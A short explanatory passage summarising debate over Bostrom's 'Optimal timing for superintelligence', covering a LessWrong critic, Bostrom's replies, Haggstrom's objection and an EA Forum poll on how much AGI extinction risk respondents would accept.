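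In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic expected people to use the calculation as a vague argument for going faster, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue that the interests of existing people are the correct standard or the one he would endorse overall, but he thinks they may be part of a more plausible view. He also wrote that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, not a level of risk he calls acceptable. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

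The few people who answered the last question in the Effective Altruism Forum poll accepted far less risk than Bostrom's simplest model allows. Their median answer for the lowest P(doom) that would make developing AGI unacceptable was 1%. One participant found even an expected million deaths monstrous, which is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.01%. More than a million people now die every week, and Bostrom would attribute many of those deaths to a week's delay in developing AGI. Anyone who thinks killing people is much worse than failing to save them will not treat those deaths as equivalent to deaths caused by AGI.
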